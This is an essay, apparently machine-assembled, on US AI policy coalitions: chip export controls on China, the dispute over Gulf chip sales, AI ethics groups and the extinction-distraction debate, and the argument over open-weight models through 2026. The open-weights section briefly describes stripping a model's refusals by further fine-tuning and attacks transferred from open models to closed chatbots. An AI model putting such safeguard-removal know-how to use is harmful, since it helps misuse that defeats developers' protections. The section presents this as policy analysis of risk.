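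The bureau took public comments after the rule was already in force. It received 43 submissions on 78 topics and answered many of them in the 2023 revision, so companies could still influence the details. Supporters of AI licensing, by contrast, needed a new law from a divided Congress.

Legal authority alone was not enough. In 2021, the NSCAI complained that the department had not yet identified any technologies under the act's provision on emerging and foundational technologies. The bureau did not use that provision in 2022 either, because doing so would have required a comment period. The act allowed officials to move quickly, but the research and the appointments do more to explain the timing.

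It also helped that both parties in Congress welcomed the controls and that Republicans wanted more of them, according to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025). Allies were harder to persuade. US officials admitted in October 2022 that no ally had promised to adopt similar restrictions and that the controls would become less effective if none did, CSIS reported. The Netherlands and Japan restricted exports of chipmaking equipment in 2023. The commission had wanted the three countries to align their policies, but the United States acted first and persuaded the other two later.

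Export law let officials decide what Nvidia could sell to China, but it gave them no general power to make OpenAI test a model before releasing it to Americans.

### Two uses of rivalry with China

Rivalry with China supplied arguments both for keeping advanced chips out of China and for not regulating American developers, since rules might slow them down while Chinese companies caught up. Supporting one policy did not require supporting the other. Hawley and Blumenthal's framework combined export controls with licences for American developers, while Nvidia argued that restricting its sales would itself weaken America's position.

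The argument that domestic regulation would help China was well established by 2023. Transformer cites Mark Zuckerberg's 2018 Senate testimony, in which he warned that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones. In a 2023 essay, Marc Andreessen called Chinese dominance "the single greatest risk of AI". A year later, a campaign website funded by his firm claimed that a California bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI".

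The AI Now Institute argued in 2023 that industry and national-security figures were using the supposed race with China to protect large technology companies from antitrust, privacy and AI rules. If these companies were national assets, any attempt to restrain them could look like helping China. Its examples include a 2021 letter in which twelve former security officials warned that antitrust bills would harm the United States in its competition with China. Politico found that all twelve had ties to organisations funded by or linked to big technology companies.

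AI Now also pointed out that China was regulating its own technology companies, with antitrust fines for Alibaba and Tencent and a growing body of data-protection law. It was therefore misleading to suggest that American companies faced unregulated rivals. AI Now traced the race argument partly to the commission, whose leaders founded the privately funded Special Competitive Studies Project in October 2021. That group favoured "non-regulatory approaches" to AI. But in its own report, the commission had called the concentration of the AI industry a threat to American competitiveness.

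The hawks' case for restricting chips was more specific. The Bureau of Industry and Security said China was using advanced computing to design and test nuclear and hypersonic weapons, improve military planning and monitor its citizens. Gregory Allen, who interviewed Buchanan, said public procurement records showed Chinese military programmes using American chips. In Semafor's *Uncommon Bonds* (2025), Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, linked the chips to the persecution of the Uyghurs.

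One commenter on the 2022 rule objected that Chinese weapons mostly used older chips, which China could make itself. The bureau conceded this was true of some weapons, but said hypersonic missiles and the supercomputers used in weapons design needed advanced chips. Peter Wennink, then chief executive of the Dutch lithography company ASML, had made a more serious objection in 2021. He predicted that controls would push China to develop its own technology, and that within 15 years it would no longer need Western suppliers. Flynn had made a similar point about chips in 2020, though he thought equipment would be much harder to replace.

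Transformer questions whether the United States and China were in the same race. China's AI+ Initiative, its main plan for using AI across the economy, does not mention artificial general intelligence, though much of Washington's strategy was based on the assumption that Beijing was pursuing it. This weakens the claim that America must develop it first whatever the consequences, but has little bearing on whether American chips should go to Chinese weapons laboratories.

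AI Now's criticism is strongest when applied to the use of China as a general excuse for avoiding regulation. There is a military case for export controls, but it does not follow that testing a chatbot for dangerous capabilities or enforcing privacy law would make America less secure. Buchanan thought safety standards could speed up a technology, as he said they had with railways. But he stressed that the administration had imposed no AI regulation on American companies and that its testing arrangements were voluntary.

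### The overlap with safety advocates

The national-security coalition and the safety advocates shared some people and a major funder, Open Philanthropy. In his 2020 paper, Flynn thanked Matheny, Khan, Helen Toner and Remco Zwetsloot, who later ran the Horizon fellowship.

They also agreed that computing power was important. Chips are easier to count and control than software because they are expensive physical objects that few companies can make. Officials used a measure of processing speed to decide which chips China could buy, and Anderljung and colleagues later suggested a compute threshold for models.

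It is less clear whether concern about advanced AI in general helped motivate the 2022 controls. Transformer says that the Biden administration adopted its policy partly out of fear of what would happen if China reached artificial general intelligence first. The rule refers to weapons and surveillance but does not mention AI escaping human control. When Allen asked whether officials had been considering the coming generation of more capable models, Buchanan said that he had long seen how much such models mattered to national security, but he would not speak for his colleagues. Allen noted that officials must justify a rule with reasons that fit the law, but need not list every reason they had.

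The two coalitions could support the same controls for different reasons. A safety advocate might hope that a larger American lead would leave time for careful testing, while a hawk might want to use it to build better weapons sooner. Talk of a race with China also gave opponents of a pause a ready reply. Dario Amodei of Anthropic belonged partly to both camps, since he called for tighter export controls to keep China from building powerful AI first.

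### The dispute over the Gulf

The hawks disagreed among themselves about whether to sell chips to countries other than China. The 2023 revision had extended the licence requirement to many of these countries, including the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which wanted to build large data centres. In 2024, Microsoft agreed to invest $1.5 billion in G42, an Emirati AI company, and the deal depended on American chips.

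CNAS's *A Fight Among China Hawks Could Imperil U.S. AI Dominance* (2024) describes a faction led by the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, who had overseen the controls on China. Her side argued that if partners couldn't get American technology, China would supply them instead. Other national-security officials were quietly reviewing the proposed licences for the G42 deal. CNAS sided with those who favoured exporting and said the partnership could be crucial to keeping America ahead.

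The more cautious officials worried that chips sold to the Gulf would end up in China. By late 2024, newspapers had reported large-scale smuggling, and Taiwan's TSMC had made AI chips that reached China's Huawei. In his interview with CSIS, Buchanan took a middle position. He accepted that American companies would build some data centres abroad, but wanted to know where the chips were going, who would use them and how many there were. He acknowledged that poor enforcement would threaten the rationale for the whole policy.

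In January 2025, the administration tried to settle the matter with a worldwide framework. It left roughly two dozen close allies unrestricted and limited sales to most other countries, including the NATO members Poland and Estonia. Semafor reported that the dispute divided both parties. Krishnamoorthi and the Republican John Moolenaar supported the framework, while the leaders of the Senate Commerce Committee, Ted Cruz and the Democrat Maria Cantwell, had warned against "draconian restrictions". Nvidia also opposed it. The administration announced the framework a week before leaving office and gave companies until May to comply, so Donald Trump would decide whether to enforce it.

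## What had AI ethics groups prepared, and did talk of extinction crowd it out?

When ChatGPT came out, AI ethics groups had more written work to draw on than safety advocates did, including years of research on discriminatory software and a set of principles that the White House had released eight weeks earlier. In April 2023, the AI Now Institute added a long list of proposals for limiting corporate power. Many people in the ethics coalition came to believe that talk of extinction was drawing officials away from this work. Studies of the public have found little sign of such an effect, but nobody has measured it among legislators and their staff.

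### The research and the Blueprint

By 2022, researchers had documented discrimination in software that was already making decisions about people. In a 2019 *Science* article, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted each patient's future costs and treated them as a measure of need. Hospitals spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the algorithm rated Black patients as healthier than they were. Robert Bartlett and colleagues found that Black and Latino borrowers paid higher mortgage rates than other borrowers who posed the same risk. AI Now's April 2023 report, *Confronting Tech Power* (Kak and Myers West 2023), cited both studies as evidence of harm.

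The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy announced in October 2021 that it would write a bill of rights for AI. It consulted the public for a year and released the result on 4 October 2022, as EPIC's *White House Releases Long-Awaited "AI Bill of Rights" Document* (2022) reported. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) has five principles:

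- **Safe and effective systems:** Developers should test a system before deployment and monitor it afterwards, and should be prepared to withdraw it or not deploy it at all.
- **Protection from algorithmic discrimination:** Developers and users should check whether a system unjustifiably disadvantages people because of race, sex, age, disability or another characteristic that the law protects.
- **Data privacy:** Companies should collect only the data they strictly need. Employers, schools and landlords should not monitor people continuously where this could limit their rights or opportunities.
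- **Notice and explanation:** People should know when an automated system is affecting them and why it produced a particular result.
- **Human alternatives:** People should be able to opt out where appropriate, and to reach a person who can correct a mistake.

The Blueprint covers any automated system that could meaningfully affect the public's rights, opportunities or access to essential services. A simple formula for scoring tenants would qualify, however little computation it used. Safety advocates mostly wanted to regulate a few very powerful models. But the Blueprint's first principle calls for independent evaluation and testing before release, which safety advocates also wanted.

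The Blueprint came with a handbook on putting its principles into practice, but it had no legal force. The CHRO Association's *White House Issues "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights"* (2022), written for heads of human resources, pointed to its disclaimer that it "is non-binding and does not constitute U.S. government policy". Civil-rights groups welcomed it anyway. ReNika Moore of the American Civil Liberties Union called it an important step and wanted no loopholes, according to The Nexus of Privacy's *White House Releases a "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights"*. The research group Data & Society, in *AI Harms Are Already Here*, offered the Blueprint as a starting point for regulation if government backed it with real enforcement power. The Blueprint did not settle which agency would enforce each principle or what the penalties would be.

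### AI Now's proposals and DAIR's reply

In 2021, the Federal Trade Commission asked several AI Now members to advise its chair, Lina Khan, on AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT during their last month at the agency. Kak and Myers West published their report on 11 April 2023, about three months before the main paper on licensing frontier models. They thought the moment was right for action and wrote that "we have strategies ready to be deployed immediately".

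Kak and Myers West argued mainly that a few companies controlled the data and computing power that AI needs, so policy had to reduce that control. They listed seven areas where they saw an opening.

| Area | What AI Now wanted |
|---|---|
| Companies' data advantage | Limits on data collection, and merger reviews that take data into account |
| Market concentration | The antitrust bills from the 2021–22 Congress |
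| ChatGPT and other large models | No exemption for general-purpose AI in the EU's AI Act, mandatory documentation and enforcement of existing law |
| Reliance on audits | Bans, moratoria and a duty on companies to show that a system is fit for release |
| Biometric surveillance | Firm limits that also cover inferences about people, such as their emotions |
| Surveillance of workers | Baseline protections, and bans on some uses and technologies |
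| Trade agreements | No clauses that would weaken national rules on AI or competition |

Some of these proposals were closer to adoption than others. The Federal Trade Commission could enforce existing law against AI companies without waiting for Congress, but the antitrust bills had expired in January 2023, when the previous Congress ended without passing them.

AI Now wanted companies to prove that their products were safe, much as makers of food and medicine have to. This resembled the licence Anderljung and colleagues proposed, but AI Now would have applied the idea to many more kinds of AI.

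The ethics groups disagreed about audits, so a congressional aide who asked for their top priority could have got different answers. The Blueprint calls for independent evaluations and public reports on discrimination. Kak and Myers West thought that advocates and officials were putting too much effort into audits, which could leave outsiders responsible for finding a company's mistakes. They gave the example of Washington state, where many advocates wanted to ban police use of facial recognition, but the state passed a weaker law, with Microsoft's support, that required audits and public consultation.

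The DAIR Institute, which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded after leaving Google, had less time to prepare its best-known intervention. The pause letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell on the harms of large language models. The four issued a formal response on 31 March, nine days after the letter, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*.

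DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* called the harms of AI "real and present" and blamed the people and companies that deploy it. The statement said regulation should focus on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices. The four authors agreed with some of the pause letter's recommendations, including watermarks for synthetic media, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them (Fox Business, *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*). Mitchell told Reuters that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

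DAIR's reply effectively challenged the pause letter, but it was not much use to someone drafting a law. It didn't propose a particular statute or agency, and it argued about a subject the Future of Life Institute had chosen.

### Ethics in federal policy before 2023

Federal officials had discussed AI ethics for years before ChatGPT but had usually done little about it. In *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, Schiff (2023) analysed 63 documents from 2016 to 2020 that the US government listed as its key AI strategy papers. He labelled paragraphs across about 2,300 pages by the problems, solutions and frames they contained.

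| Frame | Documents that used it | Documents in which it was the most frequent |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation | 59 | 40 |
| Ethics | 57 | 12 |
| Geopolitics | 37 | 4 |

Ethics appeared in nearly every document, but more often in introductions and mission statements than in detailed plans. Agencies also tended to treat it as a means to other goals. The Commerce Department, for example, worried that suspicions of bias might slow the adoption of AI. Schiff calls this layering, meaning that officials added ethics to an innovation policy that otherwise stayed much the same. Fairness, inequality, human rights, vulnerable groups and the alignment of AI with human values made up only about 16% of the problems he counted.

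He suggests several reasons. Officials might accept a technical fix for privacy or bias but not a programme to reduce inequality. They also weren't sure how to turn some ethical goals into standards. And each agency interpreted ethics to fit its usual work, so the highway safety regulator could deal with self-driving cars that crashed but had no way to address wider social injustice.

Officials were barely discussing extinction at the time, so something else must have kept ethics at the level of general statements. Artificial general intelligence came up less than once per document on average, so rarely that Schiff left it out of his main analysis of problems. Warnings from famous people such as Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk were hardly present either. Monopoly, the subject of AI Now's report, was just as rare.

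Schiff did all the labelling himself. Most of the documents came from the executive branch, so the study does not show what Congress thought. It also ends before the Blueprint, which he considers a sign of genuine interest. He advised ethics advocates to turn their concerns into workable proposals for particular agencies.

### The case that extinction crowded out ethics

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had co-written the Blueprint, told Politico in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that "there's a sense that we get one shot" before Congress stops paying attention to AI. If legislators used it on hypothetical catastrophes, they might not return to bias or privacy for years. This is close to Kingdon's view that policy windows soon close.

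Deborah Raji, the Berkeley researcher, who had attended one of Schumer's closed forums, was more concerned that a fixation on extinction would lead Congress to adopt "fundamentally inappropriate" solutions. She also thought the safety network was much better organised than its critics. The critics were trying to catch up, and in late September 2023 groups including Public Citizen, the Algorithmic Justice League and the American Civil Liberties Union held a briefing on AI and civil rights at the Capitol, which Senator Cory Booker attended.

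Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal and a co-founder of AI Now, thought that talk of extinction helped AI companies. After Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May to warn about AI, she argued in *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI's biggest risk isn't 'consciousness'* (Fast Company Middle East) that the corporations controlling AI were the greater danger. In an MIT Technology Review article that Low (2023) reposted, she said there was no more evidence that AI threatened humanity's survival than there had been in 1950. In June she called the idea a "ghost story" that was hijacking attention from the problem regulation needed to solve. She told Context that meaningful rules would come from pressure by the people most at risk of harm.

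A *Nature* editorial, excerpted in AI Now Institute's *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, objected that the extinction debate let a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate discussion of regulation. An essay in Undark argued that money and attention are limited, and noted that even the Center for AI Safety's statement had called reducing the risk of extinction a "priority".

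Talk of extinction reached people in power. By the end of May 2023, 10 Downing Street had invoked the risk and a White House strategy document had mentioned it, according to *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023). In September, Senator Mitt Romney said that testimony from RAND's Jeff Alstott and others had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul", though this does not necessarily mean he had lost interest in discrimination.

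RAND's spokesman replied that analysts could and should discuss catastrophic risks alongside other effects of AI. Some people on the ethics side agreed, including Alondra Nelson, who had led the work on the Blueprint. She endorsed the view that both present harms and uncertain future hazards "warrant urgent attention", quoted in VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement*.

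Congress's record before 2023 also makes it hard to isolate the effect of extinction talk. Whittaker herself said at a conference that Congress had failed to pass a federal privacy law for more than 20 years, according to the transcript. Talk of extinction cannot explain most of that failure. Venkatasubramanian could answer that 2023 was an unusually good opportunity, which made any distraction more damaging.

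### The headline experiments

The best experimental evidence comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports three online experiments with 10,800 people, none of whom took part more than once. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

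The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each saw five headlines with short introductory texts, one group on AI's existential risks, one on its immediate harms and one on its benefits. The fourth group saw no headlines. The headlines were real ones that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

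Participants then rated statements about whether AI could cause each outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. Not every experiment used every measure. The results below are the effects of the existential-risk headlines on these ratings. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so they adjusted the P values because, with that many tests, some results could look significant by chance. Researchers conventionally treat a P value below 0.05 as statistically significant.

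| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
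| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried that AI could cause a catastrophe, but they did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, that concern rose. Participants in the third experiment considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had seen.

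The exception is the second experiment, where the perceived impact of immediate harms fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, narrowly missing significance after the adjustment. The larger third experiment found a small, non-significant rise, which suggests the fall was due to chance. However, the third experiment had no British participants, so it was not an exact repeat.

Hoes and Gilardi's results count against the idea that reading about extinction makes people stop caring about bias or job losses. But reading five headlines is a mild treatment compared with a year of news coverage, and by 2024 many people in the control group had probably seen such coverage. The main results also come from separate ratings, so participants could give every risk a high score without choosing between them. Hoes drew a fairly modest conclusion in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming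 than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

### Search interest, followers and funding

In late 2023, Erich Grunewald looked for real-world evidence by comparing how ethics advocates and their issues fared before and after talk of extinction became prominent that spring. He worked in AI governance and disclosed that he was closer to the safety camp.

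The policy evidence was mixed. Biden's executive order dealt with bias, privacy and job losses as well as catastrophic risks. Between June and November, members of Congress introduced bipartisan bills on workers' rights, election interference and deepfakes, though introducing a bill takes much less effort than passing one. Grunewald accepted that the agenda at Bletchley was some evidence for the critics, because three of the four round tables on risks covered subjects related to extinction.

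He then analysed Google searches since January 2022. Growing interest in AI in general could have raised searches for both extinction and discrimination, so Grunewald used a statistical model that allowed for it and estimated how much interest in existential risk affected each of 14 other topics. He reported the effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much a series normally varies. A rise of 0.3 would move a topic from its 50th percentile to about its 62nd. Some of his estimates follow.

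| Search topic | Estimated effect of interest in existential risk | 95% interval | Actual change after spring 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | −0.3 | −0.44 to −0.10 | +1.3 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 | −0.24 to −0.02 | +1.0 |
| AI Now Institute | 0.0 | −0.13 to +0.29 | +0.9 |
| Algorithmic bias | +0.2 | −0.03 to +0.39 | +0.5 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 | +0.06 to +0.49 | +0.3 |
| Emily Bender | +0.4 | +0.20 to +0.59 | −0.1 |

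The negative estimate for copyright supports the critics, since Raji feared Congress would neglect present harms, including the use of artists' and writers' work. Grunewald acknowledged copyright as a possible exception. The estimate for "AI ethics" is also negative, and its interval excludes zero, though the effect is small. Searches for both topics rose overall. If the model is right, they would have risen further without the interest in extinction.

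But the model may well be wrong. It assumes that no outside event affected interest in both extinction and the other topic, and Grunewald admitted that such events probably existed. A lawsuit by authors or a new product could have changed searches for copyright in the same week as a warning about extinction. He considered each part of his evidence weak alone.

Ethics advocates also gained Twitter followers at least as quickly after extinction became a prominent topic as they had before. Whittaker, Bender and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, each had a sudden increase around that time or later. Journalists covering the warnings needed critics to quote, which may have helped. But someone who followed Bender for her attacks on talk of extinction might have learned little about the policies she wanted.

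AI ethics groups probably did not suffer an immediate loss of funding. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, or about $114,000 a year. Its August 2023 grant was $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. Ford's support for DAIR rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. On 1 November 2023, ten American philanthropies pledged more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms, without saying how quickly they would spend it. The pledge was smaller than the $330 million that Open Philanthropy had already spent on the risks of future AI. Grunewald noted that foundations can take months to approve a grant, so his figures could have missed a later decline.

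By the end, Grunewald doubted that the argument about distraction was worth having. He thought the two sides mainly disagreed about the size of the risks. A serious risk of extinction would deserve attention even if other issues got somewhat less, and a negligible risk wouldn't deserve any, whether or not discussing it distracted from them.

### Attention in Congress

Neither Hoes and Gilardi nor Grunewald measured what legislators or their staff were paying attention to. A September 2026 review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, likewise notes that the Zurich experiments leave open whether talk of extinction affects institutional agendas, funding and regulatory attention. A Senate committee with time for one more hearing has to choose between two problems, even if an ordinary reader can easily worry about both at once.

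Researchers could test the claim with the records Congress already keeps. Schiff recommended studying hearings, speeches and bills, along with interviews. *Worldwide AI ethics*, a review of 200 sets of AI guidelines, offers a simple way to classify such material by whether it deals mainly with short-term problems, long-term ones or both. Researchers could classify the material from each month of 2022 and 2023 this way to see whether discussion of discrimination fell after the pause letter and the extinction statement.

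The study would need to count the hours spent discussing discrimination as well as its share of the total. If Congress held two hearings on AI one year, one of them about discrimination, and ten the next year, two of them about discrimination, the topic's share would fall from 50% to 20% while the number of hearings on it doubled. The critics would have a stronger case if that number fell, or rose much less than it had after earlier surges of interest in technology.

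Staff time is harder to observe. Researchers could ask aides for their calendars and abandoned drafts, then compare offices that had Horizon fellows with similar offices that did not. Senators who took a fellow may already have been more worried about catastrophe, so the comparison would have to start before the fellows arrived.

The public record does not suggest that talk of extinction took over Congress's agenda completely. The Senate subcommittee that Leach studied also held hearings on journalism and election deepfakes. Congress passed neither the licensing system that safety advocates wanted nor a general ban on algorithmic discrimination. Venkatasubramanian may have been right that Congress would try to legislate on AI only once, but to show that talk of extinction crowded out other work, critics would still need to find a civil-rights measure that had enough support to pass and lost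 that support because legislators turned to extinction.

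## What did open-source advocates argue, and did it prevent limits on open models?

Open-source advocates argued that AI would be safer, and harder for a few companies to control, if anyone could download and study the models. They largely got what they wanted in Washington. By late 2026, the federal government had not restricted the release of open-weight models, and it had exempted American ones from its voluntary safety reviews. The advocates contributed to this outcome by getting officials to ask how much danger an open model adds beyond what people can already do without it. But the status quo favoured them from the start, and by 2026 they had some of the world's largest companies on their side.

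### The people who signed Mozilla's statement

Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, organised the coalition's best-known text, the *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*. It came out on 31 October 2023, the day after Biden signed his executive order and the day before the Bletchley summit. The 1,821 signatories often disagreed about technology policy. They included Yann LeCun of Meta and Anjney Midha of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, as well as Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute and Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League, whose groups were prominent critics of big technology companies.

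Open-source advocates had different reasons to want openness. Meta earned its money from advertising, so it could afford to give away a model that OpenAI would have had to charge for. Andreessen Horowitz backed start-ups, which could build on free models instead of paying a large company for access. Hugging Face's business depended on developers having models to share on its website. Three of the leading signatories came from Mistral, a young French company that released open models and was lobbying over the EU's AI Act.

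Academics who supported open models mostly wanted access to the weights, because a researcher who can only type questions into a chatbot cannot inspect the model or retrain it to test a theory about how it works. Ethics researchers hoped openness would bring more outside scrutiny and less concentrated power, but it could only partly reduce that concentration, because publishing a model's weights does not change who owns the data centres.

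### The case for openness

Mozilla conceded that people could misuse open models, but argued that they could misuse closed ones too and that public scrutiny had repeatedly made technology safer. It called the idea that only tight corporate control could protect society "naive at best, dangerous at worst", and warned that hasty regulation could concentrate power. Mozilla wanted investment in openness to support independent research, help regulators monitor large AI systems and make it easier for new companies to enter the market.

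The signatories acknowledged that they disagreed about how developers should manage and release open models. Their statement proposed no bill or exemption. Like the extinction statement, it was broad enough for rivals to sign but gave officials little to put into a law.

Supporters of open models often compare them to open-source software, but the comparison is only partly convincing. When someone finds a flaw in an open-source program, its developers can publish a fix, and most users will want to install it. But a criminal using an AI model to write malware has no reason to switch to a version that refuses. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, drew a similar distinction in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), which says developers can more easily prevent security flaws that users don't want than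 harm that users intend.

Eight days after the statement, Mozilla Foundation president Mark Surman gave senators a more specific version of the case in written evidence for one of Chuck Schumer's forums. In *AI Insight Forum* (2023), Surman said that regulation was necessary and that binding rules should apply to open-source developers too. He objected to restrictive licensing because it would turn a few dominant companies into "gatekeepers". On the same page, he linked to Sam Altman's Senate testimony and to the paper on frontier regulation by Anderljung and colleagues.

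Surman focused mainly on liability. He imagined a company that takes a leading lab's model, adapts it to support people with mental health problems, and finds that it gives harmful advice. He thought responsibility should depend on where the harm began and who could best have prevented it. The lab is usually better placed to fix a model's tendency to invent facts, for example, while the health company should deal with risks specific to its patients. Surman was therefore sceptical of many other open-model supporters' preference for regulating only the final uses of AI.

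He also wanted liability rules to treat a small nonprofit research group differently from a large company that releases models as part of its business strategy. He warned that some companies were using openness as "a facade" to advance their own interests. He did not name Meta, but Meta fitted his description of the large company. Its licence for Llama 2 required any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission, so the model was not open to everyone.

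### The case against releasing weights

Opponents of open release argued that a developer cannot take back a model once other people have copies. Hugging Face can delete a file from its site, but anyone who has already downloaded it can share it elsewhere. Mistral released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed so that no single party controls it. People can also run an open model on their own computers, where the developer cannot see what they are doing.

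Anyone with the weights can also remove the safeguards by training the model a little further until it stops refusing dangerous requests. NTIA noted that this takes far less money and skill than building a new model. A developer could try to weaken the model's dangerous knowledge before release, but in 2024 nobody knew how well such methods worked.

People also get around the safeguards of closed models, but the company running the model can monitor requests, block accounts, or fix the problem for everyone at once.

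Both sides could use the same evidence. Surman cited researchers who had used open models to develop an attack that also worked on popular closed chatbots, and he saw this as proof that openness helps outsiders find flaws. NTIA agreed that such experiments help defenders but said they can also show criminals how to attack closed models.

### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk that an open model adds beyond closed models and existing tools. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues had set out the idea in a paper in early 2024, and their co-authors included several people who had signed Mozilla's statement, such as Arvind Narayanan. NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions:

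- **Compared with closed models:** The risk is greater when the weights are public.
- **Compared with other technology:** The risk is greater than the risk from search engines, smaller AI models and other existing tools.
- **Compared with earlier releases:** The risk goes beyond that of open models already in circulation, which no new rule could recall.

Suppose that 1,000 unskilled people try to break into a company's network. The numbers are invented.

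| What they can use | How many succeed |
|---|---|
| Search engines and free hacking tools | 20 |
| Those tools and existing AI models | 27 |
| All of these and a new closed model | 30 |
| All of these and the same new model with open weights | 35 |

Of the 35 successful attackers a critic of open models might cite, 27 would have succeeded without the new model, so it is responsible for only eight. Three of those eight would have got past the safeguards on a closed version, which leaves five who succeeded because the developer published the weights. Those five support restricting open models in particular, while the other three are a reason to regulate the new model whether it is open or closed.

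The difference between 30 and 35 successes per 1,000 could matter a great deal if the attacks were serious, but researchers would need about 20,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. Officials who need that sort of proof before they restrict a model may never have it.

The third condition also lets small risks add up. If each of ten releases added five successful attackers per 1,000, the total would rise by 50 per 1,000, even though each release would look minor compared with the one before. NTIA saw this danger and said that the existence of one unsafe model does not make it wise to release another, but its method still measured each new model against a baseline that earlier releases had raised.

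### The Commerce Department's consultation

Biden's order required the Commerce Department to consult the public about open weights and report to the president. The department's NTIA opened the consultation in February 2024, held two public events and received 332 comments. It found that commenters generally agreed with using marginal risk as the test.

Existing open models looked less alarming under this test. On biological and chemical weapons, NTIA concluded that no current model, open or closed, gave people more help than they could already find on the internet. Anyone making such a weapon would also need materials, equipment and laboratory skills. The added danger from cyberattacks was unclear, though NTIA thought it might be greatest in the near term for phishing and similar deception. Open models also had benefits that closed ones could not easily match, such as letting a hospital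 analyse confidential records without sending them to another company.

In July 2024, NTIA concluded that the evidence was not sufficient either to justify restrictions on open models or to rule them out in future. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew, possibly by restricting access. The government would support research, set warning thresholds, measure how long open models took to match the best closed ones and, if appropriate, require audits.

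NTIA's finding was neutral about the evidence but favoured open release in practice, because developers could keep publishing weights until somebody showed that they should stop. Anderljung and colleagues had started from the opposite assumption, that regulators should prepare for the next generation of models to be dangerous. If NTIA had asked developers to show that release was safe, the same uncertainty could have led to restrictions.

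NTIA acknowledged that, under this approach, evidence that would justify a restriction might appear only after a dangerous open model was already public. It proposed treating the best closed models as an early warning, since open models would probably reach similar capabilities within months or years. Officials might have time to test a capability and write a rule if the gap were years, but almost certainly not if it were only a few months.

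It is hard to know how much the 332 comments influenced NTIA. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 comments from 40 federal consultations related to AI. The search terms included "open model weights", so this consultation may be among the 40, but the paper reports no separate results for it. Across all 40, universities and civil-society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did in comments of the same length, and universities cited about eight times as many research articles. This is some evidence against the idea that companies overwhelm officials with technical material, but the study did not measure whether the comments changed any policy.

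### The dispute of July 2026

In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan encouraged companies to release open-weight models. The administration was friendlier to American open models than to Chinese ones. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026), the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese AI labs to its Entity List in 2025, which would effectively have stopped American companies from using those labs' models without a licence.

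The issue became urgent in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones at a fraction of the cost. The White House accused Moonshot of training it on the outputs of an Anthropic model, a practice called distillation. Moonshot denied this. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the administration supported open-source AI but might impose sanctions on Chinese companies that stole American work, TechRadar reported.

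OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning policymakers about powerful open models that month, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*. Anthropic stressed that developers lose control of open models after releasing them. OpenAI was more concerned about distillation. It supported openness within a national framework but had not explained how the framework would work. White House adviser David Sacks warned that greater scrutiny could become regulatory capture. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, the Blueprint's co-author, worried that researchers would lose access to Chinese models.

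In Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a group of companies asked the government on 24 July not to restrict open models prematurely. By 3 August, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed it, including Meta, Nvidia, Andreessen Horowitz, Hugging Face and Mozilla. OpenAI and Google at first declined but signed within days. Asana also signed, although its co-founder, Dustin Moskovitz, was Open Philanthropy's main funder. AI Now and the Algorithmic Justice League were not among the signatories, although their leaders had signed Mozilla's statement.

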